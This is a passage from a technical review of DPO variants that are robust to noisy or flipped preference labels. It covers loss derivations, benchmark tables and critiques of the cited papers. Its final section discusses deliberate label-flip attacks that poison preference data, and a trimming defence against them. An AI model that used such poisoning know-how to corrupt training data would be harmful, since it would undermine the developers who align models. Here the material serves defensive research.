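The cancellation depends on the model treating many similar pairs alike. On a single pair, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, whereas the DPO loss can't go below zero. A model that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep reducing the rDPO loss by becoming more confident in all of them, including the reversed ones.

Small samples cause the same problem. In section five's example, a model learns a 90% preference from nine comparisons, with 20% of labels reversed. If seven of the nine favour the better response, the formula above gives a preference of 96%. If eight or nine do, which happens about 28% of the time, it gives more than 100%, and no finite margin minimises the loss.

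The correction also makes the loss noisier. For a given pair, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss over possible flips is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}}{1-2\epsilon}\,|u|.$$

At a margin of 2, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is 0.75 for a flip rate of 10% and 4.9 for 40%, while the average loss is 0.13. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, without the division by $1-2\epsilon$, the variance of the loss stays bounded at every flip rate. The division makes the standard deviation grow rapidly as the flip rate approaches 50%.

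### The error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in rDPO's estimated parameters (section five) is of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, and holds with high probability. With a further constant, the same expression bounds how much expected reward the model loses compared with the best model.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that labels flip at random, at a known rate below 50%. The SFT model must have generated both responses in each pair, and its responses must vary enough to provide information about every parameter. Each response's score, before it is rescaled into a probability, must be linear in the parameters, as when developers train only a model's last layer. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

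The theorem also requires the parameters to stay within a fixed range. This prevents the unlimited growth in the margin described above, so the theorem doesn't show that rDPO avoids memorisation when the parameters are unrestricted.

Removing the bias doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels, so keeping the bound the same requires more pairs, by the same factor as in section five's rough calculation. Matching 10,000 clean pairs would take about 15,600 pairs at a flip rate of 10% and 250,000 at 40%.

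This simplified expression leaves out constants that can be very large. One is the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope over the allowed range of margins. If scores can be as large as 40 in either direction and $\beta = 0.1$, this constant is about 9 million, so a developer can't use the bound to decide how many pairs to collect.

### Testing rDPO and choosing the rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on IMDB, where they could set the flip rate. GPT-2-large wrote four reviews for each opening, which made six pairs, and the SiEBERT sentiment classifier labelled the pairs. After removing close pairs, they reversed labels with a probability of 40% and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO's on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO reached 0.83.

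The ranking matches the theory's prediction, but the test conditions favoured rDPO. Sentiment is a single, consistent feature that a model can learn from thousands of pairs together. Training also made only about 1.6 passes over the data, which left the model little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

They also applied both corrections to the reward model in RLHF. The average reward rose from 0.78 without correction to 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO version. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model, even though it made DPO worse.

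The true rate is unknown for the HH data, so they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on a sample of test pairs. The table shows each method's improvement over the SFT model in win rate against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Llama 2 13B | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

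cDPO used the same 10% rate without a separate search, so the comparison slightly favours rDPO. That rate is also a poor estimate of the noise in HH, which was estimated at 25% to 30% in section five. Tuning finds the rate that works best with a particular model and training time, and that rate may compensate for other problems.

Tuning on noisy validation labels is reasonable if their errors are random, because random errors shrink the differences between settings without changing their order on average. If the labels share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, tuning will favour the setting that most closely reproduces that bias.

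Overestimating the rate of reversed labels can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed, so that a 90% preference appears as 74%. Assuming a rate of 10% gives a corrected preference of 80%, which is closer to the true value than 74%. Assuming 30% gives 110%, which is impossible for a probability, and the margin then grows without limit during training.

### Soft labels for individual pairs

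A single flip rate assumes that the label on an obvious comparison is as likely to be reversed as the label on a near tie. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* replaces it with a soft label for each pair, $\hat{p}$, which estimates the probability that people prefer the first response. A soft label of 0.7 could come from seven out of ten raters preferring the first response or from a model's estimate.

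Putting $\hat{p}$ in place of $1-\epsilon$ in the cDPO loss gives a weight of $\hat{p} - \sigma(u)$, so training stops when the model's implied preference matches the soft label. The paper's alternative, geometric DPO (GDPO), replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both. In the margin, the weights combine into a single factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat{p}-1)\,u\big).$$

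In GDPO, a pair with $\hat{p} = 0.5$ has no effect, and one with $\hat{p} = 1$ has the same effect as in DPO. At the start of training, cDPO and GDPO both give a pair the weight $\hat{p} - 0.5$, but the weights later differ. For a soft label of 0.7, cDPO raises the margin only to 0.85 and lowers it if it goes higher, while GDPO still has a positive weight of 0.12 at a margin of 2. GDPO therefore uses the soft label to set how much a pair counts, not as a target probability for the model to match.

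In tests with PaLM 2-XS, this worked better. The table gives win rates (%) against PaLM 2-L.

| Task | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.90 | 17.20 | 19.30 |
| HH, helpfulness | 86.21 | 83.28 | 88.90 |
| HH, harmlessness | 75.40 | 74.97 | 77.70 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.16 | 75.96 | 85.48 |
| Plasma Plan, no soft labels of 0.8 or above | 84.79 | 68.64 | 86.88 |

cDPO did worst where moderate soft labels were most common, although on Plasma Plan it was the best of the three on average at predicting which of two responses the AI rater would prefer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. A model can estimate a 60% preference accurately and still give most of its probability to a mediocre response that was common in its training data.

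The soft labels came from PaLM 2-L, which also judged the results, so any bias in its judgements would affect both. More importantly, soft labels do not distinguish disagreement from error. If the flip rate is known, the paper suggests adjusting the share of votes, $m$, to $(1-\epsilon)m + \epsilon(1-m)$. But if the votes already contain the flips, this adds the noise a second time. At a flip rate of 20%, a recorded 74% would become 64%, even though the true preference is 90%.

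### Putting the flips into the likelihood

A third way to use a flip rate is to calculate how probable each recorded label is, allowing for the chance of an error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-u)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, from 2026, arrives at the same loss by another route and calls it unbiased DPO (UDPO). With $a = \epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, it writes the loss as

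$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^u + a}{e^u + 1},$$

which differs from the previous formula only by a constant.

The two papers use "unbiased" in different senses. Averaged over label reversals, the rDPO loss equals the clean-label loss at every margin, while the UDPO loss has its minimum at the same margin as the clean-label loss. The average UDPO loss is lowest when $(1-\epsilon)\sigma(u) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-u) = \tilde{p}$, which gives the same corrected preference as rDPO.

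With limited data, however, UDPO and rDPO behave very differently. At a flip rate of 20%, UDPO gives a pair a weight of 0.09 at a margin of 2, 0.23 at −2 and 0.05 at −4. It therefore gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, whereas rDPO gives them the largest weights. UDPO's weighting protects the model from many reversed labels, but it also makes the model's confident mistakes hard to correct.

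The paper also claims that overstating the flip rate does no harm, so developers can safely choose a high value. The proof assumes that true preferences are certain, so the ideal margin is infinite. If people really disagree, overstating the rate exaggerates the majority view. With an assumed rate of 40% and no actual flips, a 60% preference becomes $(0.6-0.4)/0.2 = 100\%$. With unlimited data and certain preferences, rDPO also has an infinite optimal margin when the assumed rate is too high, although the paper says it lacks this tolerance. UDPO's practical advantage is that its loss is bounded on every pair.

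The table shows win rates (%) against the SFT model for Llama-3.2-3B, judged by GPT-5. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed, finite margin and doesn't use a flip rate.

| Data and added flips | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, none | 85.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| HH, 20% | 80.4 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| HH, 40% | 69.8 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
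| Reddit, none | 72.2 | 69.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Reddit, 20% | 64.6 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Reddit, 40% | 56.1 | 57.0 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO and rDPO both did much better than DPO, but noise correction may not explain all of the gain. On the original Reddit data, IPO did as well as either of them. UDPO and rDPO also differed by at most 2.8 points for this model. The difference was larger for Qwen-3-1.7B, which averaged 79.4% with UDPO and 74.5% with rDPO. With 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, UDPO led by about 2 points.

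In practice, $a$ is another setting to tune. Raising it also weakens training, because the largest possible weight falls from 0.33 at an assumed rate of 20% to 0.10 at 40%. A rescaled version of UDPO, which restores the maximum to 1, gave similar results and was less sensitive to the choice of $a$.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) uses the same likelihood, with a separate flip rate for every pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate this rate by logistic regression from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The regression uses the average and absolute difference of each quantity across the two responses, so its estimate doesn't depend on which response the label favours.

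If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the gradient changes direction. A pair with a rate of 80% has the same effect as the swapped pair with a rate of 20%. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label, which none of the losses with a single rate below 50% can do.

This matters when errors are concentrated. In section five's example, raters chose a fluent falsehood over the truth in 80% of certain pairs, although the overall error rate was 9.8%. Applying rDPO with the correct overall rate lowers the best margin for those pairs from −1.39 to −1.93, so the model becomes more confident in the falsehood. An accurate rate for each pair would make the model prefer the truth.

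Those rates are hard to estimate without knowing the true preferences. FA-DPO trains the language model briefly, uses its predictions to fit the flip rates, and then alternates between updating the model and updating the rates. Xu and colleagues prove that accurate flip rates lead to the right language model and vice versa, but neither proof covers the usual case, in which both start out wrong. On one dataset with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the initial training and 77% to 85% without it.

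The main experiments used Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and HH Golden, a version of HH whose chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The table gives the results with 40% of the training labels reversed.

| Method | UltraFeedback, accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback, win rate (%) | HH Golden, accuracy (%) | HH Golden, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.87 | 64.35 | 58.63 | 26.85 |
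| cDPO | 53.93 | 67.05 | 60.87 | 49.05 |
| rDPO | 47.67 | 57.80 | 56.80 | 54.10 |
| FA-DPO | 70.77 | 69.80 | 98.83 | 78.60 |

On UltraFeedback, rDPO's accuracy fell below chance. The label errors depended on the features of each pair, so some kinds of pair probably had mostly wrong labels, and a uniform correction would have amplified those errors. FA-DPO greatly improved accuracy on this dataset, but its win rate was less than 3 points higher than cDPO's.

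The simulated errors suited FA-DPO well because Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model of the same kinds of features it uses, reversing every label whose flip probability reached 80%. They limited FA-DPO to the length features to make the test harder, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.935 with the actual flip probabilities. Length alone therefore explained most of the errors. Real mistakes may depend on facts that a rater didn't know, which none of these features measure. Using FA-DPO requires knowing which features predict errors, although it doesn't require knowing the flip rate in advance.

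### Why correcting labels doesn't fix poor text

All of these losses depend on the two responses only through the margin, so none of them can supply a better response or detect when both are bad.

Correcting for reversed labels can make the effect of poor text worse. In section four's example, the SFT model wrote a good summary 60% of the time, but every pair compared a vague summary with gibberish. If 20% of those labels are reversed, ordinary DPO with $\beta = 1$ learns a margin of 0.99 instead of 2, and the good summary's probability falls to 52%. With enough data, rDPO restores the margin of 2, and that probability falls further, to 41%. The correction lowers the average reward from 1.9 to 1.8.

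As section two noted, finding poor text requires information from outside the comparisons. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, build on a method that scores each segment of a response from 0 to 4 for qualities such as correctness and clarity. Each segment's score sets its weight in the margin, so the loss does not push up the probability of a chosen segment that scores zero. They allow for errors in the scores by training on randomly altered ones, lowering those of chosen segments and raising those of rejected segments by up to one point. This protects against inaccurate scores, while the scores themselves keep the model from learning a bad passage in a chosen response.

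## Losses that give suspect pairs less weight

Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues' method for pairwise noise, doesn't need a flip rate. It uses the current model's ranking as evidence about each label, and gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under that model.

### The Dr. DPO loss

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(u)}{\beta'}\right)\right],$$

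where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and $\beta'$ (beta-prime) is a new positive coefficient. The exponential equals $\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}$, so the loss raises the probability of each recorded label to the power $1/\beta'$, averages the results and takes the logarithm. This adds one line of code to DPO.

Differentiating the logarithm divides by the average, so each pair keeps its DPO gradient, multiplied by

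$$w = \frac{\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}\big]}.$$

These multipliers average 1. As $\beta'$ grows they all approach 1, and Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the multipliers with two pairs. The first is correctly labelled and has a log-likelihood, $\log\sigma(u)$, of −0.1. The second has a reversed label and a log-likelihood of −1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$ the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the reversed pair has almost no effect. But with the recommended default of $\beta' = 1$, they are 1.42 and 0.58.

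At that setting, the reversed pair still gets more weight than the correct one. The multiplier scales DPO's own weight, $\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.10 for the correct pair and 0.63 for the reversed one. The products are 0.14 and 0.37, so Dr. DPO reduces the ratio of the reversed pair's weight to the correct pair's from 6.6 to 2.7.

The next table gives the full weight of a pair, including DPO's own, relative to a pair with a margin of zero.

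| Margin for the recorded label | DPO | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

With $\beta' = 1$, a pair with a margin of −2 pulls as hard as a pair with a margin of 2. If all margins have the same size and 10% of labels are reversed, the reversed pairs therefore supply 10% of the total pull throughout training. Under DPO, they supply 45% once the margins reach a size of 2 (section five).

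### Why random flips leave the optimum in place

The symmetry in the table leads to a simple explanation of why Dr. DPO can withstand random flips. Wu and colleagues don't give this argument, but it follows from their formula. With $\beta' = 1$ and the average taken over the whole dataset, the loss is $-\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)]$, so minimising it means maximising the average of $\sigma(u)$. A reversed label replaces $\sigma(u)$ with $\sigma(-u)$, which equals $1-\sigma(u)$. If labels flip at random with probability $\epsilon$, the expected value for a pair is

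$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \epsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(u).$$

Below a flip rate of 50%, the expected value of $\sigma(u)$ on the noisy labels increases with its value on the original labels. The parameters that maximise the average of $\sigma(u)$ on the original labels therefore also maximise its expected average on the noisy ones, even if the model can't represent every possible set of preferences.

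A classification loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. The loss $\sigma(-u)$ is symmetric because $\sigma(-u) + \sigma(u) = 1$. The DPO loss isn't, since $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) cites earlier work on classifiers, which found that symmetric losses are robust to label noise and that cross-entropy, the type of loss DPO uses, is sensitive to it.

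The trade-off for this robustness is that the best margin no longer reflects how strong a preference is. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first response, the average is $(1-p) + (2p-1)\,\sigma(u)$, which increases with the margin whenever $p$ exceeds one half. The best margin is therefore infinite for both a 51% preference and a 99% preference. Liang and colleagues prove the same result for $\sigma(-u)$, which forms part of their loss.

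In practice training stops early, so the margins retain some information about preference strength. The pull on a pair's margin is proportional to $2p-1$, so margins grow faster for stronger preferences. If every margin could move independently, a 60% preference would reach a margin of about 2.2 by the time a 99% preference reached 4. DPO's optimal margins for these two preferences are 0.41 and 4.60. Random flips slow both margins by the same factor, so training takes longer but passes through the same margins.

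The argument applies only to the expected value. A real dataset contains one particular set of flips, so a large model can still raise the average by memorising the reversed labels. The weights make memorisation harder once the model has learned the general pattern, but at the start of training every pair has a margin of zero and therefore the same weight.

The argument also depends on $\beta' = 1$. Above 1, the best margin is finite:

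$$u^* = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}},$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the recorded preference. At $\beta' = 2$, every margin is twice DPO's. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, this gives the same result as DPO with half the beta, which can't undo flips (section five). Below 1, the best margin is again infinite, but mistakes can reinforce themselves. With $\beta' = 0.5$ and a recorded preference of 74%, training corrects a wrong ranking only if the margin is above −1.05. Below that point, the labels that would correct the model have lost so much weight that training pushes the margin further down.

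### Two directions of reweighting

Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO as a form of DRO, the worst-case method from section three. Their derivation, however, looks for the nearby distribution of pairs that *maximises* the average log-likelihood, and training then maximises it too. In terms of the DPO loss $\ell$, the method solves

$$\min_{Q}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] + \beta'\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)\Big\},$$

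where $Q_0$ is the recorded distribution of pairs. This picks the reweighted dataset that the model already fits well. A worst case would pick the one it fits badly:

$$\max_{Q}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)\Big\} = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\ell/\tau)\big].$$

KLDPO, from Xu and colleagues' work on distributionally robust DPO, follows the second formula. It weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, so pairs with higher losses count more. In the two-pair example, where the losses are 0.1 and 1.0, KLDPO at $\tau = 1$ gives multipliers of 0.58 and 1.42. Dr. DPO gives the same multipliers in the opposite order. The average of the two losses is 0.55, while KLDPO's loss is 0.65 and Dr. DPO's is 0.45.

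Both are forms of tilted risk minimisation, which minimises $\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(t\,\ell)]$. A positive $t$ gives high losses more weight, a negative $t$ gives them less, and the expression approaches the ordinary average loss as $t$ approaches 0.

KLDPO gives more weight to high-loss pairs, which is dangerous when labels are reversed. With 10% of labels flipped, margins of 2 and $\tau = 1$, the reversed pairs would supply 86% of the total gradient weight, compared with 45% under DPO. Smaller values of $\tau$ strengthen the effect, and the KLDPO experiments used 0.1 or less.

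But Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO for correct labels and a shift in users' preferences (section three). In that setting, a pair with a high loss may reflect the preferences of an underrepresented group. In one test, they had the ArmoRM reward model score ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest with the lowest, so no labels were reversed by that model's standard. On the instruction-following test IFEval, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.74 with KLDPO and 0.55 with DPO. KLDPO didn't always help. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, fell from 0.44 to 0.34.

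The difference in direction also undermines the theoretical guarantee for Dr. DPO. In Theorem 4.2, Wu and colleagues state that, with high probability, the loss under any distribution $Q$ within the allowed distance is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling-error term. In the proof, they start from the average log-likelihood and show that it is at most $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\log\sigma(u)/\beta')]$. They then call this expression the Dr. DPO loss, but the loss is the negative of this expression.

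With the sign restored, the inequality gives a lower bound on the loss under other distributions instead of an upper bound. In the two-pair example, the recorded dataset is at distance zero from itself, so the theorem should cover it, yet its average loss of 0.55 exceeds the Dr. DPO loss of 0.45. The sampling term doesn't make up the difference. It is proportional to an upper limit on the log-likelihood, and that limit can be zero because a log-likelihood is never positive. Replacing the log-likelihood with the loss throughout would correct the direction of the inequality, but the result would be a guarantee for KLDPO's objective.

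### Dr. DPO's results with flipped labels

The table compares DPO with Dr. DPO and the two corrections from section seven that use a known flip rate. The DPO results are those from section five for Pythia 2.8B on HH data with random flips. The win rates again come from GPT-4's judgments.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips (%) | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips (%) | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
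| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 58.69 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

IPO, the variant with a fixed target margin, reached 61.45% accuracy with 30% of pairs flipped, which placed it between rDPO and Dr. DPO. Its win rate without added flips was 50.81%.

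Dr. DPO was the most accurate method in every column, but its accuracy fell almost as much as DPO's, by 7.4 points compared with 8.4. Its lead was 2.6 points before any flips and between 2.9 and 4.1 points afterwards. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already present in HH, which is plausible given the estimates in section five. The lead could also come from a general change in how training weights easy and difficult pairs. The fall in accuracy doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, because flips reduce the information in a limited dataset even when they don't move the optimum.

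The win rates are harder to explain. With 40% of the labels reversed, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.67% to 61.65%, although its accuracy fell by more than 7 points. Robustness would explain a stable win rate, but not a higher one. The win rate also rose, from 53.62% to 56.71%, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the output is), so a single unlucky set of samples is a less likely cause. However, if both comparisons used the same two trained models, chance variation in training could have affected both results.

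One possible explanation is that Dr. DPO trained too far on the clean labels. No finite margin minimises its loss, and flipped labels slow its progress, so the flips might act like early stopping. Another is that GPT-4 rewards features of a response that have little to do with the HH labels. Recording win rates throughout several training runs would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips isn't a good measure of how much noise Dr. DPO removed.

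Dr. DPO's gain did not come from moving further from the reference model. With 40% of pairs flipped, Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 7.96 for Dr. DPO, slightly below DPO's 8.32.

Other tests without added flips also favoured Dr. DPO. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the win rates were 63.67% for Dr. DPO, 60.54% for rDPO, 59.05% for DPO and 53.52% for cDPO. On Reddit summaries at a temperature of zero, Dr. DPO won 62.36% of comparisons and DPO won 45.06%. The DPO figure looks low compared with the roughly 61% Rafailov and colleagues reported for their own DPO model on this task, so part of the gap may be due to a weak baseline.

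### Filtering and replacing suspect pairs

ROPO combines a symmetric loss with a filter. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(u) + \alpha\,\sigma(-u)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$, usually 14, sets the balance between the DPO loss and the symmetric one. The fraction in front keeps the largest possible weight at 1. A pair at a margin of −4 has 31% of the weight of a pair at zero, compared with 7% for Dr. DPO at its default. The DPO term keeps a badly misranked pair from losing its influence altogether. It also makes the final preferences less extreme, which Liang and colleagues think could help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

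After each round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. To replace them, the model generates several new responses to each dropped pair's prompt. ROPO pairs every new response with each of the two originals, always marks the original as better, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss.

Liang and colleagues tested the filter on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, 60% had flipped labels under the ROPO loss and about 34% under the DPO loss. Filtering with the ROPO loss still discards unflipped pairs equal to 8% of the dataset, though some of their labels may have been wrong from the start. If 60% of the discarded pairs were flipped, the filter would reduce a flip rate of 20% to 10%, but a rate of 40% only to 35%.

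The next table shows what each part contributed for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates (%) against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| ROPO loss, filter and new responses | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

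Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part, but at 40% flips the loss added 3.7 points and the filter 1.7. The new responses helped most when there were no added flips, and slightly lowered the win rate at 40%. The loss on its own also did worse than DPO on the original labels, which is the cost one would expect from giving less weight to difficult pairs. (The DPO figure without added flips is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr, so that comparison is less direct.)

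On Reddit summaries the gains were much larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, the Llama model's win rate was 79.2% with ROPO and 35.2% with DPO. Even without added flips, ROPO led by 22 points. Noise in the original labels might explain some of this lead, but the test also suits ROPO because it compares the model's summaries with the dataset's chosen responses, and ROPO's new pairs train the model to prefer original responses to its own output.

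Marking every original as better can also introduce errors. If both original summaries of the marriage-proposal post are poor and the model writes a good one, ROPO will create two reversed pairs. Keeping the pair with the lowest loss helps somewhat, because a model that ranks its own summary above the originals will give those pairs a high loss.

### A worst case for the label alone

DPO-PRO, which Kim and colleagues propose, keeps the worst-case approach but applies it only to the label. It starts from a soft label, $q$ (section seven), then looks for the nearby probability that makes the current model's loss as high as possible:

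$$\hat{p} = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}.$$

The sign is negative if the model favours the first response and positive if it favours the second. The value of $\hat{p}$ always stays between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\rho$ sets how far the label can move.

With $q = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $\hat{p}$ falls to 0.56 if the model favours the first response, and the best margin drops from 0.85 to 0.22. At the same $\rho$, the best margin is zero for any soft label between about 35% and 65%, because in that range the worst-case label favours whichever response the model doesn't. DPO-PRO therefore limits confidence on uncertain pairs, whereas Dr. DPO sets no limit at its default setting.

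With ordinary yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, for example by treating a recorded win as a 90% probability. If the model disagrees with that label, the worst case raises the 90% to 99%, so a suspect pair gains weight. KLDPO also gives suspect pairs more weight, but in DPO-PRO the limits on $\hat{p}$ keep the effect small.

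Kim and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback with a Phi-3-mini model. They mixed each true preference with its reverse, giving the reverse a share $\alpha$. The table gives win rates (%) against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
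| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

Dr. DPO did best at noise levels of 0 and 0.3. At 0.6, most of the preference signal is wrong, so a method does well by learning as little as possible from it. DPO-PRO's caution helps there, while Dr. DPO does worse because it tends to follow the majority. Kim and colleagues also write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but in their results for 0.3, Dr. DPO came first with 29.14% and the best version of DPO-PRO came third with 27.76%.

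The comparison may understate what Dr. DPO can do. Dr. DPO's code averages over each training batch rather than the whole dataset, so with one pair per batch it is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues used batches of two. If 30% of labels are reversed and the better response has a margin of 2, a large batch multiplies the DPO weight of reversed pairs by 0.18 on average, and the net gradient still favours the better response. When a reversed pair is in a batch of two, the other pair is sometimes reversed too, and both keep their full DPO weight. This raises the average multiplier to 0.47, enough to turn the net gradient slightly against the better response.

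In a second task, a model wrote rules for deciding which patients of a maternal health programme should get phone calls first. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3 lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% but raised Dr. DPO's from 40.0% to 54.8% and DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. The dataset has only 190 prompts, so chance could explain part of the change. But noise also appeared to improve Dr. DPO on HH, which makes it more plausible that these robust methods need different settings when the labels are clean.

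### Limits on a batch's most influential pairs

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a few pairs can dominate a training step. When they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for three passes through the data, the 30% of pairs with the largest gradients accounted for a growing share of each update, while accuracy on new pairs stalled or fell.

CompassDPO acts on these pairs in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it mixes the loss for a few pairs with the loss for the swapped label:

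$$(1-w)\,\ell(u) + w\,\ell(-u).$$

The difference between the two losses is $\ell(u) - \ell(-u) = -u$, so the pairs with the most negative margins get the largest $w$. A budget limits the average $w$ in each batch. With 64 pairs and a budget of 3%, for example, the method could fully swap one label and almost fully swap another. It then lowers each of the highest remaining losses part of the way to a threshold, so these pairs have less influence but still contribute to training.

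The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. The table gives win rates and attack success rates with no added flips. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an answer the classifier MD-Judge labels unsafe.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B, win rate (%) | Pythia 2.8B, attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
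| DPO | 44.23 | 57.14 | 75.81 | 20.55 |
| rDPO | 46.54 | 57.77 | 82.74 | 4.51 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.41 | 17.04 | 88.93 | 2.01 |
| CompassDPO | 59.92 | 13.03 | 90.23 | 1.63 |

Dr. DPO achieved most of the improvement over DPO, and CompassDPO added 1 to 3 points to the win rate. These results are useful independent support for Dr. DPO because the researchers were promoting CompassDPO. On four outside safety tests, the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 22.85% with DPO, 2.09% with Dr. DPO and 1.95% with CompassDPO.

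Safety training may suit these methods unusually well, because refusal is the right answer to almost every harmful prompt, so exaggerating the majority preference or ignoring exceptions does little harm. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a test of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Liu and colleagues ran such a test, OR-Bench, alongside their safety measures.

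### Trimming against deliberate flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can do more damage than the same number of random errors. The methods above look for labels that contradict the model, but an attacker could flip enough related pairs to make the model learn the wrong pattern. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore remove the pairs that could do the most harm if someone had reversed them, without trying to find the reversed labels.

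They assume a simplified model in which a response's score is linear in a list of features, $\psi(x,y)$. If $v$ is the difference between the features of the two responses, the pair's gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,v$ with the original label and $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,v$ with the reversed one. Because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, reversing the label changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned. The size of this change is the pair's score. It doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.

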